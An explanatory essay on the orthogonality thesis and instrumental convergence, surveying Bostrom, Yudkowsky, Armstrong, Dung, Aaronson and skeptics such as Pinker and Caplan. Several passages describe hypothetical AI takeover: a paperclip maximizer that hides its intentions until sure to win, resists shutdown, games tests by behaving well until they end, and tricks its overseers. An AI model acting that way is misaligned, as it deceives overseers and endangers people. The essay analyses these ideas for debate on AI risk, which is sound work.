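# The orthogonality thesis: what it says about possible AI goals, and what it takes to predict likely ones

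## What the orthogonality thesis says

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any ultimate goal. If that is right, a machine could be far more capable than any human being and still have no ultimate goal except to increase the number of paperclips in the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He was asking what people could predict about a superintelligence, a machine that reasons far better than they do, and he warned against assuming that it would share the values we associate with wisdom, such as curiosity, humility or concern for others.

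Writers on the dangers of advanced AI have relied on the thesis ever since. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes it as one of two cornerstones of almost the only theory available about what such a machine would want. The thesis claims only that an AI could have almost any goal. It is easy to confuse this with the claim that the AIs people actually build will probably have strange goals, which needs evidence about how people build them.

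### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom defines the thesis as the claim that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". He uses both "intelligence" and "final goal" in a narrower sense than usual.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whether or not the ends are good. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly around it and so count as intelligent in this sense. The narrow definition suits Bostrom's purpose,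 because what a system might do to the world depends more on its skill at getting results than on whether a philosopher would call it reasonable.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines a final goal as an end that an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Two people may learn the same carpentry skills, one because they need a table and the other because they like the work. Only the second person has carpentry as a final goal.

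The standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It may understand metallurgy, finance and human psychology better than anyone alive, and it studies them because that knowledge helps it make more paperclips. Miller and colleagues imagine trying to argue with such a machine as it prepares to turn your body into raw material. If you pointed out a mathematical error, it would accept the correction. But telling it that your life has value would give it no reason to stop, unless sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips.

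### The exceptions

The definition includes "more or less" to allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a very complex goal. Bostrom adds that a goal only counts as an agent's own if it is tied into how the agent makes decisions, which may require some processing power and perhaps some intelligence. An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid can exist, but if it can alter itself, it might not stay intelligent for long.

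Some goals are impossible for any agent to achieve or to pursue optimally. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of wanting the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give a subtler example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. An agent earns a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it acts at step t. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step would always earn more, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing, so there is no best way to pursue this goal even though it is well defined.

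These exceptions look marginal. They rule out goals that are contradictory, intractable, self-undermining, or too big for the mind that would hold them, but they still allow goals such as making paperclips or promoting human welfare.

### Weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for every tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated, and that pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder than working out how to achieve it.

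His argument for the strong form uses a thought experiment. Suppose rich aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and we would remember to eat, do research and keep the factories running along the way. So people could already do the reasoning a paperclip maximizer needs, if someone paid them. The strong form adds that a mind could do the same reasoning unpaid, because it wants paperclips, and that it wouldn't need a blind spot to stop it from noticing how pointless paperclips are.

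Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, puts the strong form in terms of program length, and this makes it easier to see what someone could dispute. On her reading it implies roughly

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant,

so that you can write the clever part and the wanting part separately and join them at a fixed cost. Taylor thinks this is false. Goals are stated in terms of some picture of the world, and a more intelligent agent revises its picture, so in her view the two parts do not come apart so cleanly. Someone could accept that objection and still hold the weak form, which requires only that the agent be possible, at whatever cost.

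Miller and colleagues use "weak" and "strong" differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong version is that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in *any* environment, and their weak version is that for almost any pairing there is *some* environment where it is possible. They argue against the strong version because a machine surrounded by powerful rivals might rewrite its own goals so that others could trust its promises, and how it rewrote them would depend on its intelligence. From here on, "weak" and "strong" have Yudkowsky's meanings.

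### One possible agent, somewhere among all designs

Both of Yudkowsky's forms of the thesis concern the full space of possible designs. He writes that the thesis is a claim that "there exists at least one possible agent such that" some condition holds, and he denies that it applies to every architecture or every way of constructing agents.

Yudkowsky's example of an architecture that cannot take every goal is AIXI-tl. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. It considers every hypothesis about its surroundings that a program could express, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. As Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges, AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it. AIXI-tl is a version with limits on running time and program length. According to Yudkowsky, this design can only have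 goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Reworking it to aim for huge diamonds to exist in the world, rather than for the inputs that tend to accompany diamonds, would not be easy.

Wyeth and Hutter have since loosened that limit a little by replacing the reward with a much wider class of utility functions, which score the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The main condition is continuity, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to the score. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy still exists. But the score still depends on what the agent has done and seen, so a goal about diamonds has to be defined in terms of evidence of diamonds.

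None of this counts against the thesis. It is an existence claim, so it holds if one architecture can carry a goal, even if another cannot. But the restriction matters a good deal for real machines, because developers use only a few methods. The thesis is compatible with those methods making some goals hard or even impossible to produce.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The letter *c* stands for a level of capability, *g* for a final goal and *m* for a particular way of building AI. P(*g*) is the probability that an agent has goal *g*, and P(*g* | *c*) is that probability given that the agent's capability is *c*.

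- **The existence claim.** For almost every pair (*c*, *g*), there is some possible agent with capability *c* and goal *g*. This is what the thesis asserts.
- **The independence claim.** P(*g* | *c*) = P(*g*). Learning how capable an agent is tells you nothing about its goals.
- **A goal forecast.** P(*g* | *m*) = some number. If people build AI by method *m*, this is how likely goal *g* is.

The first contains no probabilities. The other two make no sense until someone says which agents we are drawing from, such as every AI system built this decade or every system produced by a certain training process.

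Suppose three methods of building AI have each produced a hundred systems, fifty of modest ability and fifty highly capable. Each system's goal is either to make paperclips or to promote human welfare.

| Method | Modest, paperclips | Modest, welfare | Highly capable, paperclips | Highly capable, welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 1 | 49 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 49 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 45 | 5 | 45 |

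All four pairings occur under every method, so the existence claim is true throughout this small world. Under method A, 59 of the 100 systems want human welfare, including 49 of the 50 highly capable ones. Learning that a system is highly capable therefore raises the probability that it is benevolent from 59 to 98 percent. Under method B, it lowers that probability from 41 to 2 percent. Capability and benevolence are not independent under either method. The overall probability that a system is benevolent also depends on the method. It is 59 percent for A, 41 for B and 90 for C. Knowing only that all four pairings are possible is not enough to predict any of these figures.

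Under Method C, 90 percent of systems are benevolent at every level of capability, so the independence claim holds exactly. A proof of independence would therefore show that capability doesn't help predict an AI's goals, but it wouldn't show that those goals are likely to be alien. That conclusion needs a further premise, that the method used to build the AI produces mostly alien goals.

The independence claim is stronger than the existence claim. If independence holds, and capability *c* and goal *g* each have some chance of occurring, then the chance of finding them together is P(*c*) × P(*g*), which is above zero, so the pairing must be possible. The existence claim does not imply independence. It could hold even if row A did not include its one highly capable paperclip maker, because an agent can be possible without anyone having built it.

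Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be practically easy to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. The same paper also claims that a machine with a simple goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering and does not follow from the thesis. The If Anyone Builds It website supplements a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superintelligence would be lethal. Its page *Orthogonality* says that any given method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instill than others, and that the thesis does not specify which.

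Other wordings make the thesis sound like a claim about correlation. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes, calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables". To a statistician, both that phrase and "orthogonal" suggest a lack of correlation, but the rest of Bostrom's sentence is about which combinations are possible, which is the existence claim again. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) still uses the stronger reading. It describes the thesis as assuming an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and objects that the two developed together in evolved creatures. That is a reasonable objection to independence, but it does little to show that a clever paperclip maker is impossible. The forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* separates the two questions, granting that such a machine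 is possible but disputing that realistic training and competition would produce one.

### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom argues that we can predict some things about an unfamiliar AI even if final goals can vary so widely. One way he suggests is through the instrumental convergence thesis, which claims that agents with many different final goals would pursue similar instrumental goals, because the same few things are useful for almost any purpose. The clearest example is staying in existence. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will both usually achieve more if nobody switches them off. Bostrom's other examples are keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

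Even a small goal can have this effect. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use further resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by using extra resources and has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop.

Together the two theses form the core of a well-known worry. Orthogonality removes the assurance that a very capable machine would be benevolent, and instrumental convergence suggests that a machine with an apparently harmless goal might still compete with people for resources and resist being switched off. The second step is contested. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence combines two claims, that certain things would *help* with a wide range of goals and that a wide range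 of agents would therefore *pursue* them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may pass up something useful for one goal for the sake of the others. He argues that supporting the worry requires showing that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

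Tarsney is more sympathetic, and he defines instrumental convergence in terms of probability. Roughly, something is instrumentally convergent if an agent with *randomly generated* final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. The randomness represents our ignorance of what the agent wants. Tarsney assumes it in his model rather than deriving it from the orthogonality thesis. A developer who knows how a system was trained may be much less ignorant of its goals.

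## The inference from intelligence to benevolence

Many people find it natural to think that a superintelligence would be good. The argument is that there are truths about right and wrong, and a machine that reasons far better than we do would discover them and then act on them. The orthogonality thesis is an objection to the last step, since a machine that knew everything about ethics might still have no wish to behave ethically.

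The philosopher Stuart Armstrong wrote *General Purpose Intelligence* to defend the thesis against this line of thought. He concedes that some philosophers will find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but says the opposing view, that any sufficiently intelligent being would necessarily behave morally, is "surprisingly common". In the opening note to his forum draft of the paper, he describes his target more bluntly as the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". He adds that the paper succeeds if it forces people with that instinct to argue for it instead of treating it as the default.

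### People who have drawn the inference

Armstrong names two people who make this inference. Kornai started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent, to be consistent, must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents. Waser argued that certain moralities act as attractors, so that any AI that starts out under some mild constraints will drift toward those moralities.

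A more surprising example is Yudkowsky, who is now among the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill us. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs what he believed in 1997. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can't affect what we should do and we can act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed to work out what that meaning is, so he thought we should build a superintelligence to do it. Anyone who objected that the machine would wipe us out had to be saying either that wiping us out is right or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine isn't wrong.

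Yudkowsky later decided that he had been treating "should" as a kind of force that would bind any mind that derived it. He had unknowingly equated what people mean by "right" with an argument that could compel every possible mind.

In an email of 6 December 1998, Yudkowsky defended the view against Bostrom, who would name the orthogonality thesis fourteen years later. Bostrom had written that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognize good and bad, but that whether it would be motivated to act on this was a different question, so people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted to program an AI to look for correct answers, whatever they turned out to be. He feared that a built-in value such as human survival, with "human" defined too rigidly, would keep people alive for trillions of years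 with no way to relieve their boredom. But he was less confident than his later account suggests. He admitted that there would be "a REAL problem" if superintelligences turned out not to follow morality, and he saw no way to find out except to try it.

Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. The gap seemed minor, but to fill it he had to think for the first time about how to write a morality into a machine. The next year, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features a benevolent AI would need.

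Elon Musk made a related argument in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the mission of his AI company, xAI, is to understand the universe, and that an AI with that goal would be curious and would rather watch humanity develop than replace it with more rocks or robots. He said it would also have to care about truth, because a rocket designed on false beliefs blows up. Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe too, and they aren't expanding the territory of chimpanzees. He also pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists discovered new physics. Musk replied that people have set aside protected areas for chimpanzees, and that getting rid of humanity would gain an AI very few extra robots. He added that "these things are only probabilities".

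Musk's argument differs from Yudkowsky's 1997 view because it starts from a goal. He claims that a machine whose goal is to understand the universe would probably spare us, not that any sufficiently intelligent machine would. The orthogonality thesis doesn't contradict this, and it supports the idea that such a machine is possible. The argument could still fail because training might not produce the goal, as Musk accepts, or because the goal might not protect us. A machine could satisfy its curiosity about humans by keeping a few thousand of them, or by experimenting on them. Either failure would matter a great deal if humans could not control AI, and Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report that Musk told employees humans will inevitably be unable to control it one day.

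### Guaranteed benevolence and likely benevolence

There are two claims here that people often run together:

- **The guaranteed version.** Every sufficiently intelligent agent is benevolent.
- **The likely version.** A sufficiently intelligent agent that people actually build will probably be benevolent.

A single possible counterexample refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees benevolence, but it barely weakens the claim that intelligence makes benevolence likely. Under method A in the earlier table, the single highly capable paperclip maker proves that there is no guarantee, yet a highly capable system is still very likely to be benevolent.

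It also matters which agents "every" covers in the claim that every superintelligence would be benevolent. If it covers every mathematically possible agent, AIXI is a counterexample, because it could pursue paperclips with perfect skill. But nobody can build AIXI, so someone could still claim that every superintelligence *humans could build* would be benevolent. Refuting that claim requires a counterexample that humans could build.

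Armstrong considers two claims about buildable superintelligences. Convergence is the claim that they would all have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is the weaker claim that there are large categories of goals none of them could have. Either claim would contradict his version of the thesis, but wouldn't be enough to make us safe. Incompleteness could be true just because superintelligences couldn't have some obscure goals that nobody cares about, and they could still have the goal of making paperclips. Convergence would help only if the goals in the small set were good.

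### What someone who denies the thesis must hold

Armstrong argues for the thesis in three stages. The first concerns agents that could exist in our universe, whether or not people could build them. He imagines an agent like AIXI, with impossibly large resources and some goal G, designing a more modest agent to pursue G in our world. If the imaginary designer could succeed, the modest agent is possible. To deny this, he says, you would have to believe that for some goal G, a human society would fail to design an efficient agent even with strong motivation, huge resources and a million years, and that no training or evolution could ever produce one.

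The second stage concerns AIs of about human ability. People have wanted very different things, from sainthood to murder, and Armstrong thinks that if we could build a human-level AI at all, we could build one with any goal that some human has had. He also suggests ways to extend the range beyond those goals. For example, a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, and a program could work the same way, with one simple part that counts paperclips and punishes the rest of the system when the count is too low.

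The third stage is superintelligence, where he thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable. His best argument uses an oracle, a superintelligence that does nothing except answer questions accurately. If an oracle is connected to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips, the AI can ask what each available action would lead to, then take the one that yields the most paperclips. The combined system is a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, so anyone who thinks such a system is impossible has to say that oracles are impossible too.

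He ends with a list of what someone must hold in order to deny the thesis for superintelligences that people could build:

1. For some goal G, a being with that goal cannot build a superintelligence that shares it, although the being can build a superintelligence and one with goal G could exist.
2. Goal G cannot arise by accident either, and mistakes in design do not much widen the range of possible goals.
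3. Nobody can build oracles or general-purpose planners, or turn a superintelligence's planning ability to a new purpose.
4. A superintelligence will always be able to trick its overseers, however careful they are.
5. We can create an algorithm that takes certain actions if it will go on running afterwards, but we cannot create one that takes the same actions if we will then switch it off.
6. An AI will always come to care about things in the real world for their own sake.
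7. No trick that anyone could think of would constrain a superintelligence's goals.

In the fifth item, Armstrong imagines promising a kind AI something wonderful in return for a day of making paperclips, then switching it off that night and starting a fresh copy in the morning. In the sixth, he imagines an AI that only cares about what happens inside a video game, and that might give us advice about paperclips in exchange for favors in the game.

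A critic could easily believe the fourth item on the list, and Armstrong admits that his argument from oversight fails if the AI is so far beyond us that it can fool any group of people. He also says that his results make the thesis more likely for agents we could build, but don't prove it. But the first and third items seem hard to accept. It would be strange if a machine could predict the consequences of any action, but lost that ability as soon as someone used the predictions to make paperclips.

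Someone who holds only the likely version doesn't have to accept anything on the list. They can agree that someone determined to build a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could succeed, and still expect that developers who are trying to build a kind AI will almost never end up with a paperclip maximizer.

Some people expect superintelligences to become benevolent whatever their designers intended. Armstrong asks why, if designers can't get the goals they aim for, we should expect the results to cluster around a few good goals instead of varying more widely. It's a fair question, but the answer depends on what kinds of mistakes the designers make.

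### Knowing what is right and caring about it

The claim that intelligence makes benevolence likely has more serious defenders than the instinct Armstrong was attacking. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung discusses two arguments that connect intelligence to morality, but only the first is about likelihood.

The first argument is that intelligence and moral thinking are linked. Müller and Cannon point out that humans can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. Railton suggests that the abilities to respond to evidence and to what matters morally may develop together. One of his reasons is that psychopaths show certain cognitive deficits. If he is right, it might be difficult to remove one ability without damaging the other, and a machine that became superintelligent would usually become moral in the process.

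Dung notes that this conclusion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because Railton doesn't say that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. But if Railton is right, the thesis would give us much less reason to worry.

Dung replies that moral understanding does not entail moral motivation. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and answer every question about what it ought to do. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it could reconsider that goal but wouldn't want to, because changing it would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

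One objection is that people do revise their deepest goals. Dung offers two possible answers. The true final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises by reflection. Or humans and machines may differ, because in many current AI systems the final goals come from a process separate from the system's reasoning.

This reply works well against the idea that a machine could reason its way out of a settled goal, but I think it works less well against Railton, because his suggestion is about how a machine would get its goals.

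If learning to solve hard problems also tends to produce concern for others, few superintelligences will start out with making paperclips as their only goal, so it won't matter much that those few would keep that goal.

To undermine the orthogonality thesis, Dung says, a critic would need to show that a system must have particular goals in order to have, or to learn, certain abilities. He thinks current AI is evidence against this. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding some of its behavior, and they can reward almost anything. Game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because that earned points. But Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the ability to handle complex tasks across the real world, and he isn't sure how far the point extends to systems trained in other ways.

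The second argument Dung discusses would support the guaranteed version. He takes it from Häggström, and it has three premises:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- A superintelligence could know them.
- Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it (moral internalism).

Together these premises seem to imply that a superintelligence would have to be moral. They are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

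Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could say all the right things and feel no pull to do any of them, but they deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgments. They can say the same about a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. Internalism allows for such a machine and only changes how we should describe what it said. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, on which moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

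### Aaronson and the "practical" version

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he rejects the orthogonality thesis "in its practically-relevant version" and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. He says that some brilliant people care mostly about heroin, but that when intelligence and goals diverge that much, something has usually caused the divergence.

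Aaronson's main argument is that education has improved what people want. He credits it with widening our empathy and helping to end slavery. If intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, he reasons, education would only make people better at getting what they already wanted, and we should prefer anyone with bad values to stay ignorant. He therefore concludes that the practical version of the thesis is false.

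He also treats the Second World War as a test. The Allies had most of the best scientists, and he thinks that was partly because their cause was better. This is weak evidence, because many of those scientists were Jews who had fled the Nazis and had strong reason to oppose Hitler regardless of their intelligence. Armstrong opens his own paper with a list of scientists that points the other way, including Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, whom he counts among the few who showed genuinely evil behavior. We can't infer from either list how often intelligence and decency go together, because both men chose their examples to make a point.

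The argument from education is better, but it may depend on what people already care about. A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum essay that quotes Aaronson with approval, replies that a child who learns that stealing hurts the victim may stop because the child already cared about hurting people, while a psychopath who learns the same fact may carry on. On this account, knowledge improves behavior by helping people act on moral goals they already have, and it would help a paperclip maximizer make more paperclips.

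Another commenter says that Aaronson takes the thesis to be stronger than it is, since it only denies that intelligence and goals *must* go together. The commenter is right about the thesis, but Aaronson had already granted that they need not go together. He is disputing something closer to the independence claim. He made this clearer in a 2025 comment below his post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where he gave as a human example of orthogonality the belief that having a PhD doesn't make you any less likely to become a Nazi. That belief is about a correlation, and it could be false even if many Nazis had PhDs.

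The forum essay goes further than Aaronson. It argues that if moral realism is true, a superintelligence would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would change its goals to match. In response to the usual thought experiment, the essay says we can also imagine a being that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it rejects. We wouldn't expect to get such a being by building something very good at reasoning in general, and the essay argues that the same is true of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer.

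The comparison works for beliefs. A being that reasons well should end up believing in evolution, and perhaps in moral truths too, if there are any. But one commenter points out that moral truths could be objective and still not motivate everyone who knows them, so the argument needs a separate premise about motivation. The essayist agrees, and defends that premise with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. Anyone fully rational, the essayist says, would see that this indifference is irrational and drop it. Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't include that kind of rationality, so the essayist needs a reason to think that building a machine that plans well would also make it able to be moved by such reasons.

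### How much the thesis changes the risk

The essayist puts the probability of the orthogonality thesis near 50 percent, and suggests that someone who was 99 percent sure that AI will kill us all should become only about 50 percent sure. The new figure is roughly the product of the two probabilities, so it depends heavily on how likely the thesis is.

Let *q* be your credence, or degree of belief, that a superintelligence must be benevolent. Let *p* be the chance that it has harmful goals if it need not be benevolent. There is no risk from harmful goals in the first case, so

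risk = *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × *p* = (1 − *q*)*p*.

Accepting the thesis means setting *q* to zero, which leaves a risk of *p*. The numbers below are an illustration, not estimates.

| Credence that superintelligence must be benevolent | Risk if *p* = 0.1 | Risk if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| *q* = 0.3 | 7% | 56% |
| *q* = 0 (thesis accepted) | 10% | 80% |

Accepting the thesis sets *q* to zero but provides no information about *p*. Someone who starts with *q* = 0.3 should therefore raise their estimate of the risk by a factor of 10/7, from 7 to 10 percent if *p* is 0.1, or from 56 to 80 percent if *p* is 0.8. The disagreement about *p* matters far more, because it changes the risk by a factor of eight.

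The thesis matters most to someone who was nearly certain that intelligence guarantees benevolence, as Yudkowsky was in 1997. If *q* is 0.99, accepting the thesis multiplies the estimated risk by a hundred. It should hardly change Aaronson's estimate, because he already grants that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible. His *q* is zero, and his doubts are all about *p*. In 2023 he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2 percent. By 2025 he still didn't know whether goals and abilities are orthogonal in the sense that matters in practice, but he had come to think governments should be more cautious anyway.

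Armstrong is just as restrained, saying that the thesis matters to people who build AI mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they will have to work carefully to instill the goals they want. Their chance of success is a question about *p*, and it depends on their methods and on what values the resulting systems turn out to have.

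## Skeptics of AI risk who separate intelligence from goals

Some of the best-known skeptics of AI risk agree with Bostrom that intelligence and goals are separate, but they conclude there is little to fear. They argue that people who worry about a machine takeover have noticed that clever humans often want to dominate others, and wrongly assume a clever machine would too.

### Human drives and machine intelligence

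The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from the book, he says that people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that humans combine intelligence with a desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. A machine designed by people need not combine them. It could be like the shmoos, creatures in the comic strip *Li'l Abner* that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

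The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They say intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Zador and LeCun suggest that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. If male and female elephants are about equally intelligent, the comparison supports their claim that intelligence alone doesn't produce the drive, but it is little evidence of what a machine would want.

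Zador and LeCun also rely on the claim that AI never went through natural selection, so it has no survival instinct and its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". The last part is a forecast about engineering. It assumes that AIs will end up with the goals their developers intend, which doesn't follow from the fact that they didn't evolve. In a public debate in 2023, LeCun again denied that AI threatens human existence, partly because he expected people to solve the problem of making it safe.

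In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a coauthor of the scenario *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximizer. Two months later he published a much longer criticism of Alexander's position, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

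One of his supporting claims from 2018, that most AI experts weren't losing sleep over a takeover, now looks doubtful. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

### Pinker's objection to the paperclip maximizer

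Pinker's *Popular Science* article also calls the paperclip scenario self-refuting. He says it requires engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. He says it also requires an AI that can rearrange matter but can't work out what people meant by an instruction. He considers understanding a speaker's intentions and balancing conflicting goals to be part of intelligence. In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces, he says that a system pursuing one goal and oblivious to every other would be "artificially stupid".

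This is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation. A paperclip maximizer could understand that its makers wanted only a modest supply of paperclips and still have no motivation to stop there. It also wouldn't need to balance conflicting goals, because it has only one.

His point about the engineers is better, because it concerns which machines people will actually build. Developers do test their systems, and they have strong reasons not to release one that would kill them. But the tests might not work, since a machine that understood them might behave well until they were over.

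### Caplan and Yudkowsky

The economist Bryan Caplan grants even more than Pinker does and still isn't alarmed. In 2016 Yudkowsky set out his case in four statements and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan went through them in turn:

1. **Orthogonality.** Yudkowsky's statement included the claim that AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan agreed with that part and found the rest too full of jargon to judge.
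2. **Instrumental convergence.** A paperclip maximizer would want resources, and would hide its intentions until it was almost certain to win. Caplan agreed.
3. **Rapid gains in capability.** AIs might become far more capable than humans, perhaps very quickly. Caplan thought this implausible.
4. **The conclusion.** Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem. Caplan disagreed.

He called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, because no species is automatically nice, including ours. He said that to reach Yudkowsky's conclusion, the first statement would have to become something like "AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found that plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he was no more afraid of those AIs than of the governments. Giving AI a larger role in nuclear politics made him slightly less worried, because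 human error and passion have played such a large part in it.

Caplan's amendment replaces a claim about what is possible with one about what is likely, and Yudkowsky accepted that only probabilities matter. Yudkowsky then asked whether Caplan was calm because he thought that a paperclip maximizer smarter than us wouldn't be dangerous, that AIs wouldn't become much smarter than humans, or that nobody would build anything so un-nice by accident.

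Caplan had already answered the second question in his post, where he doubted that AIs would quickly surpass us. He gives much less support for the idea that dangerous AIs would have to be built deliberately. One reader pointed out that every large computer program has had bugs. Another said that instrumental convergence, which Caplan accepts, seems to make dangerous AIs easy to build by accident.

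### The separation blocks both inferences

The people in this dispute share a starting point and reach different conclusions because they add different claims to it.

| | Shared starting point | Added claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Being smart is not the same as wanting something | Engineers will test AI before they trust it, and intelligence is not unlimited power | Takeover scenarios are preposterous |
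| Zador and LeCun | Intelligence provides means, not goals | AI will have the goals we set | An accidental takeover is unlikely |
| Caplan | AIs are not automatically nice | AIs won't race far ahead of us, and dangerous ones will mostly be deliberate | There is no special cause for alarm |
| Yudkowsky | AIs are not automatically nice | AIs could gain capability fast, and power helps with most goals | Unfriendly AI is a critical problem |

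If almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, a superintelligence could be a paperclip maximizer or a selfless shmoo, so intelligence guarantees neither kindness nor a desire to dominate. Separating intelligence from goals can't settle how dangerous AI will be, because it doesn't show whether real AIs will be more like the paperclip maximizer or the shmoo.

Pinker's argument does work against the people he describes, who reason that a smarter AI would domesticate or exterminate us as we did less intelligent animals. A reader of Caplan's post reasoned in nearly the same way, comparing AI to the new species of humans that wiped out the Neanderthals. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a machine might take power even without inheriting our taste for conquest.

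### Power as a means

Under instrumental convergence, even a machine with no fear of death has a reason to avoid destruction. The same reasoning applies to the safeguard that Zador and LeCun mention, Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. A machine that took the ban on harmful inaction seriously would have a reason to stay switched on and seek control in order to protect people, perhaps by taking dangerous things out of human hands.

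The *AI 2027* passage that opens Pinker's November essay also fits this pattern. In it, the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone because people are in the way. The scenario may be far-fetched, but it doesn't depend on the AI having an urge to dominate.

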